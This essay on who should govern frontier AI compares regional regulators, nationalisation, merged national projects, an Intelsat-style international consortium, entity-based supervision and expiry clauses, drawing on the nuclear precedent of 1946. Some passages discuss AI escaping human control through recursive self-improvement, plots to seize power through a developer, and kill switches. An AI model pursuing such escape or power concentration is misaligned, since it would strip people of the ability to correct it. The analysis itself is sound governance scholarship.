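Ten regional regulators make more mistakes in total than a single regulator, and at first their decisions are no better on average. But their mistakes are easier to detect. If a single regulator approves a harmful AI tool, every hospital has it, and a rise in deaths might be blamed on a bad winter. If one regional regulator approves it, doctors can see that patients in neighbouring regions are doing better. The regulator can then withdraw the licence and warn the other nine. If a regulator wrongly rejects a good tool, its success elsewhere would reveal the error.

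The regulators must think for themselves, though. If all ten rely on the manufacturer's tests, they will probably all miss the same flaw.

The harm must also stay where it starts. A bad sepsis tool hurts only patients in the hospitals that use it, but an AI system that could spread across the internet would threaten everyone as soon as one regulator let it through. If one regulator had a 10 per cent chance of allowing a disaster, ten acting independently would have a 65 per cent chance. Ostrom's police research suggests a mixture in which local or specialised bodies regulate most uses of AI, and a central laboratory tests the few models that could cause harm everywhere.

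America has already tried something like step-by-step adaptation with self-driving cars. Federal, state and local officials all had a role, and Narayanan and Kapoor describe their approach as light-touch. Cruise, an aggressive developer, lost its licence and fell behind its more careful rival, Waymo. Officials did not first have to agree on who should govern self-driving cars permanently.

### The market and the language of inevitability

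Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, argues more generally against central control in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He was responding to Senator Bernie Sanders, who wants the government to own half of each large AI company, and to reports that Trump officials had discussed taking shares. Thierer calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and such shares or profit-sharing deals "soft" nationalisation. He opposes both because he thinks nobody knows in advance which designs and products will work, so companies have to try them and let the bad ones fail. A government that owned AI companies would, he argues, have to choose which ones to back, and would probably do so for political reasons. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to every industry.

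This is a good argument against a government choosing which models to build. It is weaker against licensing or inspection, which would leave companies free to experiment within limits. Companies also learn from markets only what customers notice and pay for. Owners of steamboats, mines and meatpacking plants all neglected safety while the harm fell on other people, and Narayanan and Kapoor credit regulation with ending such races to the bottom.

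Thierer's views are also hard to reconcile with Ostrom's. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Thierer urged Congress to write a national framework for AI promptly, because companies could face many different state rules. But a mistake in a national framework would apply in every state. He could fairly answer that companies often build one product for the whole country, so a mistake by California may affect other states anyway.

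James O'Sullivan also distrusts the AI companies. In his essay *The Politics of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025), he argues that talk of an inevitable superintelligence gives these companies authority. People who believe that it is coming whatever they do, and that only a few engineers understand it, will let those engineers decide what to do about it. Questions about workers or surveillance then seem minor compared with the fate of humanity, and fewer people ask whether anyone should build superintelligence at all.

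O'Sullivan's argument has some merit. Several proposals for pacing AI development come from the people developing it and assume that they will continue to do so. But the same talk can also give power to governments. Amodei's comparison of advanced chips to nuclear weapons became part of the case for subduing his own company. A forecast can also be true even if it benefits the people who make it. O'Sullivan's argument is therefore a reason to ask for independent evidence about superintelligence, but not to assume that it will never arrive.

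### Policy that stands still and then jumps

American federal budgets mostly don't fit the view that governments adapt in small steps. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, with their colleagues, divided the budgets from 1947 onward into dozens of kinds of programme and calculated how much each programme's funding changed every year, adjusted for inflation. Many small, independent adjustments should produce roughly a bell curve. But most of the changes were tiny, with few moderate ones and far more enormous ones than a bell curve would predict.

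Statisticians measure this pattern with kurtosis. To calculate it, they raise each value's distance from the average to the fourth power, average the results and divide by the square of the variance. The fourth power gives rare, large changes a lot of weight. The invented budgets below all have roughly the same variance but very different kurtosis.

| How a budget changes over a century | Kurtosis |
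|---|---|
| Up or down by 3% every year | 1 |
| Varies according to a normal distribution | 3 |
| Up or down by 1% in 98 years and by 20% in two | 40 |

Real federal budgets are much more like the last row than the second, with a kurtosis far above 3. Baumgartner and Jones call this pattern punctuated equilibrium, a term from evolutionary biology. They explain it partly by the fact that politicians can attend to only a few subjects at a time, so most policies continue unchanged while problems build up. Institutions with many vetoes add to the delay. When a scandal or disaster draws attention to a problem, policy may change more in a year than in the previous twenty.

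Their best-known case is American civilian nuclear power. For years, an agency and a congressional committee that both favored the industry set policy with little interference. Then opponents took their complaints to other committees, the courts and state regulators, and support for nuclear power collapsed. Overlapping authorities can limit the damage from a mistake, as Ostrom hoped, but here they gave opponents several places to attack an established policy.

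Narayanan and Kapoor themselves complain about the veto points that keep Washington from acting. Baumgartner and Jones would expect such veto points to produce long inaction followed by sudden, large change, which is a serious problem for anyone who expects smooth adaptation to AI. Officials who ignored AI for years might rewrite the rules within a few weeks if an accident frightened them.

A jump in a programme's budget does not decisively settle who governs, because the programme can lose the money a few years later and Congress has final authority both times. The budget data therefore weaken the claim that change will be gradual, but they do not show that anyone will permanently settle who governs AI. They suggest that governments should prepare reversible measures in advance, so that frightened officials have them ready when policy changes suddenly.

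### How institutions change without a break

The political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen think institutions can also change profoundly without a sudden break. In *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), they describe several ways this happens. One is layering, in which reformers who can't abolish an old rule add new ones on top of it until the institution works differently. Another is conversion, in which people keep a rule but reinterpret it to serve a new purpose.

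Thelen's research provides an example of conversion. In 1897, Germany's conservative government passed a law that gave craftsmen's associations control over apprenticeships, in order to strengthen the craftsmen as a counterweight to the socialist labour movement. A century later, the training system that had grown from this law served large industrial firms and trade unions helped to run it, although no single decision had brought about the change.

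Budget figures would miss most gradual transformation, because a programme can receive the same money each year while its purpose changes completely. So the data from Baumgartner and Jones do not show that such transformation is rare. But the German example took most of a century, and institutions may not have that long to adapt to AI.

AI law is already changing through reinterpretation. In a statement to Congress, Thierer quotes the view that existing law, on data security for example, applies to AI systems as it would to anything else. More troublingly, the September ruling let the Pentagon blacklist Anthropic under a law about sabotage, although Congress never voted to give the Pentagon that power over AI companies. Reinterpreting existing law can spare a country an upheaval, but it can also transfer power without giving voters a say.

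Mahoney and Thelen also describe drift, in which a rule stays the same but its effect changes because the world around it does. Amodei's complaint about surveillance illustrates this. The freedom to buy personal records without a warrant threatened few people when it took a team of analysts to make sense of one person's data, but the same law allows mass surveillance if AI can analyze everyone's. If legislators wait for more evidence before acting, a law's effect may change without their having decided to change it.

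### The condition on which gradual change depends

In a September 2025 post on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that their thesis is more likely to fail if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. They still doubted that this would produce superintelligence, because many limits on AI's power are external, such as regulation and the time it takes to run an experiment. The AI Futures Project, which published the much faster forecast *AI 2027*, disputes this. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the ideas that advanced AI will spread slowly and that strict speed limits hold back its progress.

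By 2026, Narayanan was giving the exception more prominence. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he told a conference of AI researchers that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. In September, he argued that people can stay in control as long as AI research still depends on them at enough points. Full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without people, could break that control. He thought regulating such self-improvement would be better than limiting compute. Amodei, who expects much faster change, has since asked for laws to prevent it.

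A leading defender of gradual adaptation accepts that governments may need to regulate one development before it happens. His reason is consistent with Lindblom and Popper, who both assumed that people would survive a mistake, notice it and be able to correct it. Gradual adaptation works only under those conditions. An AI disaster that killed most people could leave nobody able to correct it. A mistake that killed no one could be just as permanent if it gave a small group control of the courts, the army and the AI systems that everyone else would need to remove that group from power.

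## What a settlement could consist of, and the danger of centralising power

Anyone who wants to prevent a permanent mistake by settling matters early has to say who should hold final authority. Most proposals take one of five forms. The state could own the companies that build frontier AI, or merge their work into a single national project. Several governments could run a project together. If the companies stayed private, the state could require a licence to train or release a powerful model, or it could supervise each company as a whole, as it does banks.

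| Form | Who may stop a model | Who gets access | Who checks the checker | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public ownership | Ministers, or managers they appoint | Customers, on terms the government sets | Legislators, courts and auditors | Sell the companies |
| One national project | The project's leaders and the president | The government first, others by permission | Legislators and courts, with no rival developer to advise them | Rebuild private competitors |
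| Multinational consortium | Member governments, by vote | Members first, then countries that follow the rules | The members watch one another | Renegotiate the treaty or withdraw |
| Licensing | An agency, before training or release | Paying customers | Courts, legislators and companies that appeal | Repeal the law |
| Supervision of the developer | A supervisor, at any time | Paying customers | Courts, legislators and companies that appeal | Repeal the law |

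The details of a particular scheme could change these answers, and a country could combine several forms. But an agency that licenses or supervises a company can stop its models without building any itself. Under the other three forms, governments would both build models and have the power to stop them.

### The case for public ownership

In May 2026, Taimur Baig, chief economist of the Singaporean bank DBS, and Anthony Annett, formerly of the International Monetary Fund, argued in The Business Times for nationalising parts of the AI industry. In episode E178 of the DBS podcast *Kopi Time*, they discuss a milder version, in which the public sector would hold a substantial part of the companies' shares.

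They compare AI to nuclear technology, which governments control because it can power a city or destroy one. They also fear that a few firms will turn economic power into political power. They think the public deserves a dividend because it paid for decades of the underlying research and produced the models' training data.

These arguments support different policies. The public could collect its dividend through a tax, without owning anything. Preventing a catastrophe requires the power to stop a model, which a regulator can have without owning a company. Only the fear of companies' political power clearly supports public ownership, which would give that power to officials, who might abuse it too.

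American politicians have mostly discussed partial stakes. *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reported that Trump was still considering them on 1 November. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat that week, supports a 50 per cent public stake in the largest AI companies, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally which AI risks*.

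Buying half of the shares in the big AI companies would be expensive. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX were together worth nearly $4 trillion in June, according to Daily Maverick's *The surprising new socialist inclinations of big tech* (2026), though some of that value comes from SpaceX's rocket business. The government could try to take shares without paying, but the American constitution requires it to compensate owners when it takes private property for public use.

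A government stake might also bring less control than voters expect. Anthropic's founders keep a bare majority of the votes, so a government that bought half of the remaining shares would have only about 25 per cent. It would profit when the company grew but would still need a separate law to stop a model.

In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) calls for full nationalisation. He attacks a draft bill, supported by Anthropic, that would let regulators block a model that risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion of damage. He describes this as permission to kill up to 50 people. That is unfair, because a threshold for blocking a model in advance does not by itself excuse a company from lawsuits or prosecution for smaller harms.

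His better point is that people outside the companies cannot tell whether executives who warn of extinction mean it or are promoting a share sale. But inspectors could find that out without the state owning the companies. Nationalisation might even leave the public knowing less, because governments can classify what their own laboratories do.

### Khanna's reply

In The Business Times' *Who should own AI?*, Khanna replies to Baig and Annett that AI is many industries, including chip factories, data centres and thousands of small firms that build products on other companies' models. A company that adds a chatbot to a delivery app poses almost none of the dangers that Baig and Annett describe, and a state that took it over would lose the benefits of competition and gain almost nothing. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Khanna also rejects the comparison with uranium, because uranium can be fenced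 in and guarded, while much of AI is already on people's laptops.

He concedes that the case for state control is strongest for frontier models, and he wants the state to "hold the keys" to the few systems capable of causing a disaster. This concedes much of the argument, because few people want to nationalise ordinary technology such as delivery apps. His remaining objection is that state-owned laboratories would be slower and less inventive. That matters a good deal to people who want new medicines soon, but much less to those who think frontier AI is already advancing too fast.

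The point about fencing applies better to open-weight models already in circulation than to new frontier models, whose data centres are hard to hide. The harder problem is enforcing limits in other countries. Koonin (2026), of Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues that governments can regulate how people use AI at home, but that limits on frontier development are so difficult to verify that enforcing them is fundamentally different from enforcing earlier rules on dangerous technologies. A country that nationalised its own AI companies would still struggle to verify what other countries were developing.

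### Aschenbrenner's prediction

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the American government would take over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), whether or not anyone thought it a good idea. He wrote in *IV. The Project*, part of Situational Awareness, that "some form of government AGI project" would exist by 2027 or 2028. AGI usually means AI that can match people at essentially all economically useful mental work.

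Aschenbrenner expected the leading companies to merge more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site, and Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. The government might work with the companies as it does with Boeing, and would not have to own them. He thought the change would be abrupt, like the response to Covid in March 2020, when American politicians went from dismissing the danger to shutting down the country within weeks.

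His reasons are partly practical. He thinks private firms cannot keep Chinese spies from stealing their models, and that competition would prevent the firms from slowing down at the most dangerous moment. He also thinks that no chief executive should command something comparable to a nuclear arsenal. He trusts courts, elections and the army's traditions more than any company's board, because they have restrained governments for hundreds of years.

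One safeguard Aschenbrenner cites is that generals can refuse illegal orders. But that safeguard depends on people, and a president with an obedient AI workforce could do without many of those people. Aschenbrenner admits that hardly anyone has worked out the checks and balances for his project, and suggests that the Senate should confirm its senior officials.

In mid-2026, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, graded his prediction "Open". Security agencies had become more involved, but the government had launched no project. It still had not launched one by December, with up to two years left before his deadline. Defence contracts alone should not count as fulfilling the prediction, since the Pentagon already had them in 2025. A merger of the companies would count, but the Pentagon's campaign against Anthropic had, if anything, made a merger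 less likely.

Officials had meanwhile found that they could block the release of models the government did not own. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group ARI, says the Trump administration regularly blocks frontier releases without specifying its criteria. Aschenbrenner was right that the government would not leave the companies alone, but so far it has given them orders without taking charge of their research.

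### What merging developers would gain and lose

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson argue that merging competing developers would reduce the pressure to hurry and neglect safety, but would also remove the rivals best able to notice and expose an abuse of power. They conclude, with a great deal of uncertainty, that merging is "probably net bad".

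They doubt that merging Western AI projects into one would reduce racing as much as people hope. Regulation could slow private companies down without a merger, and companies already have some reason to scrutinise one another's systems and compete on safety. Merging also wouldn't end the race with China. Pooling Western chips might widen America's lead and give it time to pause, but China might respond by merging its own companies, trying harder to steal the American model, or blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Security could improve because a single project has fewer networks to defend, or get worse because it is a more valuable target.

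Hadshar and Davidson are more confident that merging would concentrate power. A private company sells its best models partly because customers would otherwise go to a competitor. A monopoly could keep its best models for itself and its friends in government. Legislators could order it to share them, but a later government or the project's own leaders could abandon that policy.

How well rival developers protect everyone else depends on how much they can see of each other's work. Suppose each of five developers has a 2 per cent chance of containing a plot to seize power. If they merged, the single developer would have the same 2 per cent chance, but no rival could expose the plot. If they stayed separate, there would be more possible plotters, but each would have four rivals that might catch it.

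| Chance that any one rival exposes a plot | Chance that a plot escapes all four | Chance of a successful plot with five developers | Chance after merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66% | 6.4% | 2% |
| 33% | 20% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 50% | 6% | 0.6% | 2% |

In this example, five developers are safer than one only if each rival has at least a one-in-three chance of exposing a plot. That looks optimistic today, because the companies hide their unreleased models from one another. But rivals with comparable AI could help defeat a plot that nobody had exposed in time. A merged project would also be more tempting to seize, so the example's figure of 2 per cent may be too low for it.

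Hadshar and Davidson think the difference between good and bad versions of either arrangement matters more than the number of developers. A central project might do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models nearly as capable as its best with private companies that adapt and sell them. Or several companies might continue developing AI but need a central body's approval before training much more capable models.

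Their verdict depends partly on their estimate that the danger from AI with the wrong goals is below 10 per cent. Someone who thought it far higher could reasonably accept more risk of dictatorship in return for less racing.

They also argue that the companies won't necessarily merge. Frontier models are becoming very expensive, but a second developer can still make money if the revenue from them is more than twice the cost of building them. The government could also limit how far ahead the leader gets by requiring it to sell to its competitors models trained with a tenth as much effective compute as its best one.

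### Sharing control among governments

If several governments ran a project together, each would have a reason to watch the others. MacAskill and Hadshar describe a precedent in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). Intelsat was the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. America could have built one alone, but it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and imposing a system would have hurt that effort.

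The founders signed an interim agreement in 1964, only two years after America decided to negotiate. America started with 60.1 per cent of the votes and a guarantee that its share would never fall below 50.5 per cent. Important decisions also needed up to 12.5 percentage points of the vote from other members, so America could block any decision but could not make the important ones alone.

MacAskill adapts this to AI in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). America and eight allies would found the project and hire one or more companies to do the work. Members would stop training frontier models outside it. America would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough for routine decisions. Releasing a model would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, meaning America and at least five others.

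The requirement for the founders' agreement matters because without it America might be able to make every major decision alone. Companies could buy some of the 23 per cent of shares that MacAskill leaves for later investors, but they would have no vote. If companies bought all of those shares and only voting shares counted, America would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, just over two-thirds. The draft treaty at the end of MacAskill's proposal omits the requirement for the founders' agreement.

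MacAskill also proposes physical safeguards in case America ignores the rules. Half of the data centres would be in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches. Each country would hold part of the encrypted model, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree to unlock it. But computers ordinarily have to decrypt a model to run it, so whoever controlled the computers could copy it then.

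Most of the world's people would have no founding vote. China could join later, but MacAskill assumes that America would not accept it as a founder. He calls the membership unjust, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible alternative to one country making all the decisions. He also writes in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* that if AI improves fast enough, the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government. In that case, voting rules written for a research project would become something like a world constitution.

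### Regulating the company instead of the model

Licensing and supervision would both leave competing developers in place. El-Sayed wants an agency like the Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines, to evaluate frontier models before release. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) think AI changes too quickly for rules that depend on the features of a particular model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, they propose rules that cover a whole company once it spends more than, for example, $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

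Their main evidence is a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. It would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. The same month, OpenAI released its first models that reason at length before answering. The smallest almost certainly fell below the threshold, yet it was better at coding than many frontier models. If a rule were instead based on dangerous abilities, a company could avoid it by not testing for them.

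A supervisor could also examine matters that aren't specific to one model, such as how a company guards its research secrets, whether an employee could sabotage its security systems, and what the company does with unreleased models.

A company might try to escape the rules by splitting its spending among several smaller firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking law already deals with this by treating firms under common control as one. They have no good answer to another objection, that cheap models from small developers may eventually become dangerous too. Strict rules for everyone who had such a model would threaten personal liberty, so they recommend spending heavily on defences.

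They also leave open how strict supervision should be. It could range from little more than publishing safety information to the constant inspections that nuclear power stations face. Only a version that let the supervisor stop a model would assign final authority.

Who would check the supervisor is also undecided. Lawfare examines a proposal, borrowed from finance, for an industry body that would make binding rules for every frontier developer. A company could appeal to a government agency and then to a federal court. The danger is that the companies would write lenient rules for themselves. ARI says each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years, which is a poor record on which to base self-regulation.

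A supervisor that acts too freely can do harm as well. After Washington's June order against Anthropic, Lee (2026), in *Is Singapore ready for an AI outage?*, pointed out that a bank or hospital can lose a service without warning when a government stops the model it runs on. A supervisor with milder options, such as freezing new features while existing ones keep running, would have less reason to hesitate in an emergency.

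### Whether an expiry date would help

Governments could try to escape the dilemma by merging the developers only while AI was most dangerous, then restoring competition. Intelsat shows that a powerful country will sometimes keep an agreement to give up control later. America promised in 1964 to renegotiate its terms, and under the permanent agreement of 1973 it accepted a 40 per cent cap on its share of the votes and gave up its right to have an American company manage the system.

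But America had expected its technical lead to shrink anyway. It mainly wanted control over early choices, such as which kind of satellite to use, and was willing to give up later influence to get that control. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that America might refuse a similar trade if its lead in AI were growing. This is the commitment problem again, because the project would have to give up its power just when it had become strong enough to keep it.

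MacAskill's draft treaty for AI is also temporary. Members would make permanent arrangements within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever came first. An expert committee could rule on whether AGI had arrived, so anyone who controlled the committee could delay the deadline. The draft has no provision for members failing to agree. If AI is improving itself by then, the project could also become much stronger than its members during those five years, before they met to replace it.

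An expiry clause is stronger if the authority ends unless legislators vote to renew it. Some proposals instead keep a restriction in place until the government meets certain conditions. Heffernan's *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment* describes a bill in Congress that would pause the training of large models until a new department was fully staffed and had issued its rules. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty.

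Even a fixed end date can be postponed. In 2001 Congress set several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act to expire in 2005, then repeatedly extended some of them until they lapsed in 2020. Officials can nearly always point to a remaining danger. With AI, the project asking for more time would also produce much of the evidence about the danger.

Others can enforce the date only if they can withhold something the project needs. Congress could fund it one year at a time, much as the Constitution limits army funding to two years, but this would matter less if the project earned its own income. Foreign suppliers could refuse to deliver more chips, unless the project had already stockpiled enough. Private companies with their own researchers and nearly equal models would be a more durable check. But keeping them in business would preserve part of the race between developers that the merger was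 meant to end, so a merger that ended the race more completely would be harder to reverse.

A temporary power to stop models is easier to end than a temporary monopoly on building them. If a licensing law lapsed, the companies would still have their staff, computers and models, whereas ending a merged project would mean dividing its researchers and data centres among new owners. According to *Liability for misuse of models*, a post on LessWrong, Ball has proposed, as a transitional system, private standard-setters that would need government licences and face periodic reviews. Such reviews let a government replace a bad overseer without rebuilding an industry.

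But rules that expire easily can lapse too soon. A licensing law that ended on a fixed date would let every company start racing again the next day, whether or not anyone had solved the safety problems that led to the law.

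## Nuclear weapons as a precedent for both sides

In the summer of 1946, less than a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, Congress put nuclear technology under public ownership. In the same months, American diplomats proposed a world authority that would own the means of making atomic bombs everywhere. That plan had failed by the end of the year, and governments spent the next 25 years assembling weaker rules instead. People who expect AI to force a settlement can cite the 1946 law as a precedent, while gradualists can cite the decades of rule-making that followed the failed plan.

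### A quick settlement at home

The army supported the first atomic energy bill before Congress. Scientists campaigned against it, and Congress and President Truman eventually rejected it because it gave the military too much power, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. Truman signed a rival bill on 1 August 1946.

The US *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created an Atomic Energy Commission with five members, whom the president appointed and the Senate confirmed. The act made the Commission the owner of all plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, and of every plant that could make enough for a bomb. Private owners of such material lost their title to it but received compensation. Companies could run the plants under contract, with frequent inspections. The armed forces could appeal the Commission's actions to the president, whose decision was final.

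The Act was unusually decisive for legislation, but it mainly took power from generals. The government had paid for the wartime bomb programme and already controlled it, so Congress didn't have to overcome a powerful company. The Act is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if Congress tried to take over OpenAI or Anthropic, even if one accepts Thompson's comparison between AI and nuclear weapons.

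Congress also wrote into the Act that nobody could yet tell how civilian atomic energy would change society, and that the law would need revision from time to time. The 1946 rules barred commercial licences for any activity that produced bomb material. Reactors make plutonium as they run, so private nuclear power stations were practically impossible. The first big revision came in 1954, when a new Act let private firms build and own reactors under licence. The government owned the fuel until August 1964, according to statutory notes on CustomsMobile. A decade later, Congress broke up the Commission, partly because critics objected that it both promoted nuclear power and policed its safety.

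The ban on private atomic bombs has lasted, and nobody seriously proposes to lift it. The civilians' victory over the army was less durable. During the 1950s, presidents used a power in the Act to hand most of the bombs to the armed forces, but kept the final say over whether to use them.

### The plan for a world authority

In March 1946, a group of advisers that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer completed the Acheson–Lilienthal Report for the State Department. They thought inspections alone could not stop a country from secretly building a bomb. As Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) explain in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, the advisers wanted a new United Nations authority to own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb fuel. The authority would spread its plants among several countries so that, if the system collapsed and each government seized whatever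 was on its soil, none would start far ahead of the others.

Bernard Baruch, a financier Truman had chosen as his negotiator, toughened the plan and presented it to the UN's Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, offered a very different one.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who would run the dangerous plants | A UN authority | A UN authority, with mining left to private firms | Each country |
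| First step | Sharing information in stages | A survey of Soviet resources | A ban on atomic weapons |
| When America would give up its bombs | At the end | At the end | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Punishment for cheating | Left open | Swift penalties, with no veto | Each country's own laws, with the veto intact |

At the end of December, ten of the UN commission's twelve members voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The historian David Holloway explains in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* that the plan went no further because the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council.

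The two countries could not find an order of steps that was safe for both. Inspecting first would have revealed Soviet mines and laboratories to a country that had atomic bombs and could still abandon the deal. If America destroyed its bombs first, it would have to trust a closed country not to build any. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviets' only leverage was American ignorance of their science and uranium, and that Baruch wanted them to give it up before America decided whether to go through with the deal.

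America also had military reasons for keeping the bomb. It was sending its soldiers home while Soviet troops remained in Europe, and it refused to give up its atomic deterrent without adequate controls, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

Stalin did not intend to wait for an agreement. He had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and his scientists tested one four years later. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, advised in 1944 that other countries could catch up within about four years. But many officials sided with General Leslie Groves, the head of the American bomb project, who thought the Soviet Union lacked the necessary industry and high-grade uranium. That mistake made the threat of an arms race seem much less urgent than it was.

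Much of the argument was about the veto, though it was probably the least important issue. Critics at the time, including Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann, pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the voting rules were. Baruch had stressed the issue so much in public that he had little room to compromise.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that removing one cause would not have saved the plan. Better policymaking would probably not have been enough either. Historians disagree about some details. Gregg Herken thinks Baruch made his changes partly because he wanted a plan of his own, while Shane Maddock thinks Baruch may have designed it as propaganda. They also disagree about how much the discovery of Soviet spies hardened American policy. Vladislav Zubok has speculated that if Stalin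 had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating.

Stalin's cables show that in November 1946 he approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies within the Security Council system. According to the Wilson Center essay, this does not mean he wanted an agreement or thought one possible, since he also had reason to look cooperative while his scientists worked on the bomb. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. If Gromyko was right, even a fairer plan than Baruch's would have failed, and the lesson for AI is that a deal depends more on whether both rivals want one than on how it is drafted.

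The years that followed are also a test of the argument that a state will attack before a rival overtakes it. Several American generals wanted to use force before the Soviet Union had a bomb, and even the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted America to threaten war. No president did so. America had fewer than 20 bombs in 1947, a new war would have been terrible, and many officials wrongly expected the American monopoly to last for years. Because the restraint was partly due to that mistake, it is only weak evidence that a better-informed government would also hold back.

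### Rules that governments added one at a time

The first permanent institution, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), opened in 1957. It helps countries use nuclear technology and checks that they do not divert civilian material into weapons, but it does not own their mines or reactors.

In 1963 America, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. America wanted about seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. Each side could largely detect the banned tests from a distance, so neither had to let in the other's inspectors.

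The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed, opening for signature in 1968 and taking effect in 1970. It allows the five countries that had already tested a bomb to keep their weapons, provided they negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The other members promise not to acquire any and accept IAEA inspections, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. More than half a century after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect, nine countries have them. The treaty permits five of these countries to have them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and went on to build or keep weapons, though Israel has never confirmed having any. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. South Africa secretly built six bombs, then dismantled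 them and joined the treaty in 1991.

Inspectors also missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq, a member of the treaty, and discovered it only after the Gulf War of 1991. The IAEA then asked countries to accept broader inspections, including at undeclared sites. This is the kind of correction gradualists hope for, although it took a war to reveal the mistake.

The treaty did far less to restrain the countries that already had bombs. American and Soviet stockpiles had passed 10,000 warheads by 1959 and kept growing long after 1970. The two governments negotiated limits on their missiles separately, in the SALT agreements of the 1970s. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* points out that these agreements prepared the way for later treaties that cut existing arsenals, though they made no cuts themselves.

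The four tests of a decisive settlement give quite different results at home and abroad.

| | Assigns final authority? | Binds the losers? | Reached within a few years? | Hard to undo? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American control of bombs (1946) | Yes, to the president | Yes | Yes | Yes, so far |
| American state ownership of bomb fuel (1946) | Yes, to the Commission | Yes | Yes | No, Congress ended it in 1964 |
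| Baruch Plan | It would have | No, the Soviet Union refused | Never adopted | Never adopted |
| Non-proliferation regime | No | Most of them | No, it took about 25 years | Partly, since members can leave |

The non-proliferation regime fails the first test because the IAEA can only report a country that breaks the treaty to the Security Council, where the five countries that the treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons all have a veto.

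### How much of the peace was luck

Gradualists can fairly say that the world got through the Cold War without a world authority. The blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), by Signore Galilei, suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single monopoly on a dangerous technology. The nuclear record supports that claim, but it is less clear whether partial enforcement was safe, because the world came close to disaster under it.

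On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles and reported a false alarm. The satellites had registered sunlight reflecting off clouds as rocket launches. It is uncomfortable that so much depended on one man's scepticism, although nobody can say how close the world came to war. Soviet leaders might have waited for radar to confirm the attack even if Petrov had reported it as real.

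The decades without nuclear war are only weak evidence that the yearly risk has been very low. If the risk had been 1 per cent in every year since the first Soviet test in 1949, the world would still have had a 46 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war. At 0.1 per cent a year, the chance would have been 93 per cent. That is only about twice as high, so we cannot infer with any confidence which of the two risks is closer to the truth. The peaceful outcome is strong evidence against very high risks, because at 5 per cent a year the chance of getting this far would have been only about 2 per cent.

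This weakens the gradualists' reading, but it doesn't show that the Acheson–Lilienthal authority would have been safer. Its designers prepared for the possibility that it would collapse and governments would seize the plants on their soil. That could also have started a war, so avoiding one may have taken luck under either system.

### Where AI differs

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies that compare AI with nuclear technology. Hatz argues that the differences between the two do not make the comparison useless, since people can also learn from it which nuclear policies would fail for AI. Most of the differences help one side of the settlement debate more than the other.

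Private companies build frontier AI, whereas governments funded and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades. This difference supports gradualists who doubt that a state could take control of AI as quickly as Congress took control of nuclear technology in 1946. AI companies have shareholders, lawyers and customers, and would be very expensive to buy. The difference also gives people who predict a settlement a reason to expect a fight, because AI companies would have to give up control of systems they had built, while no company had its own bomb in 1946.

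Commercial use supports the gradualists' case more clearly. Hardly anyone depended on nuclear energy in 1946, so a state monopoly disrupted very little. Congress still began to relax that monopoly once private power stations looked worthwhile. Millions of people already use AI at work, and their work would be disrupted immediately if the government took those tools away.

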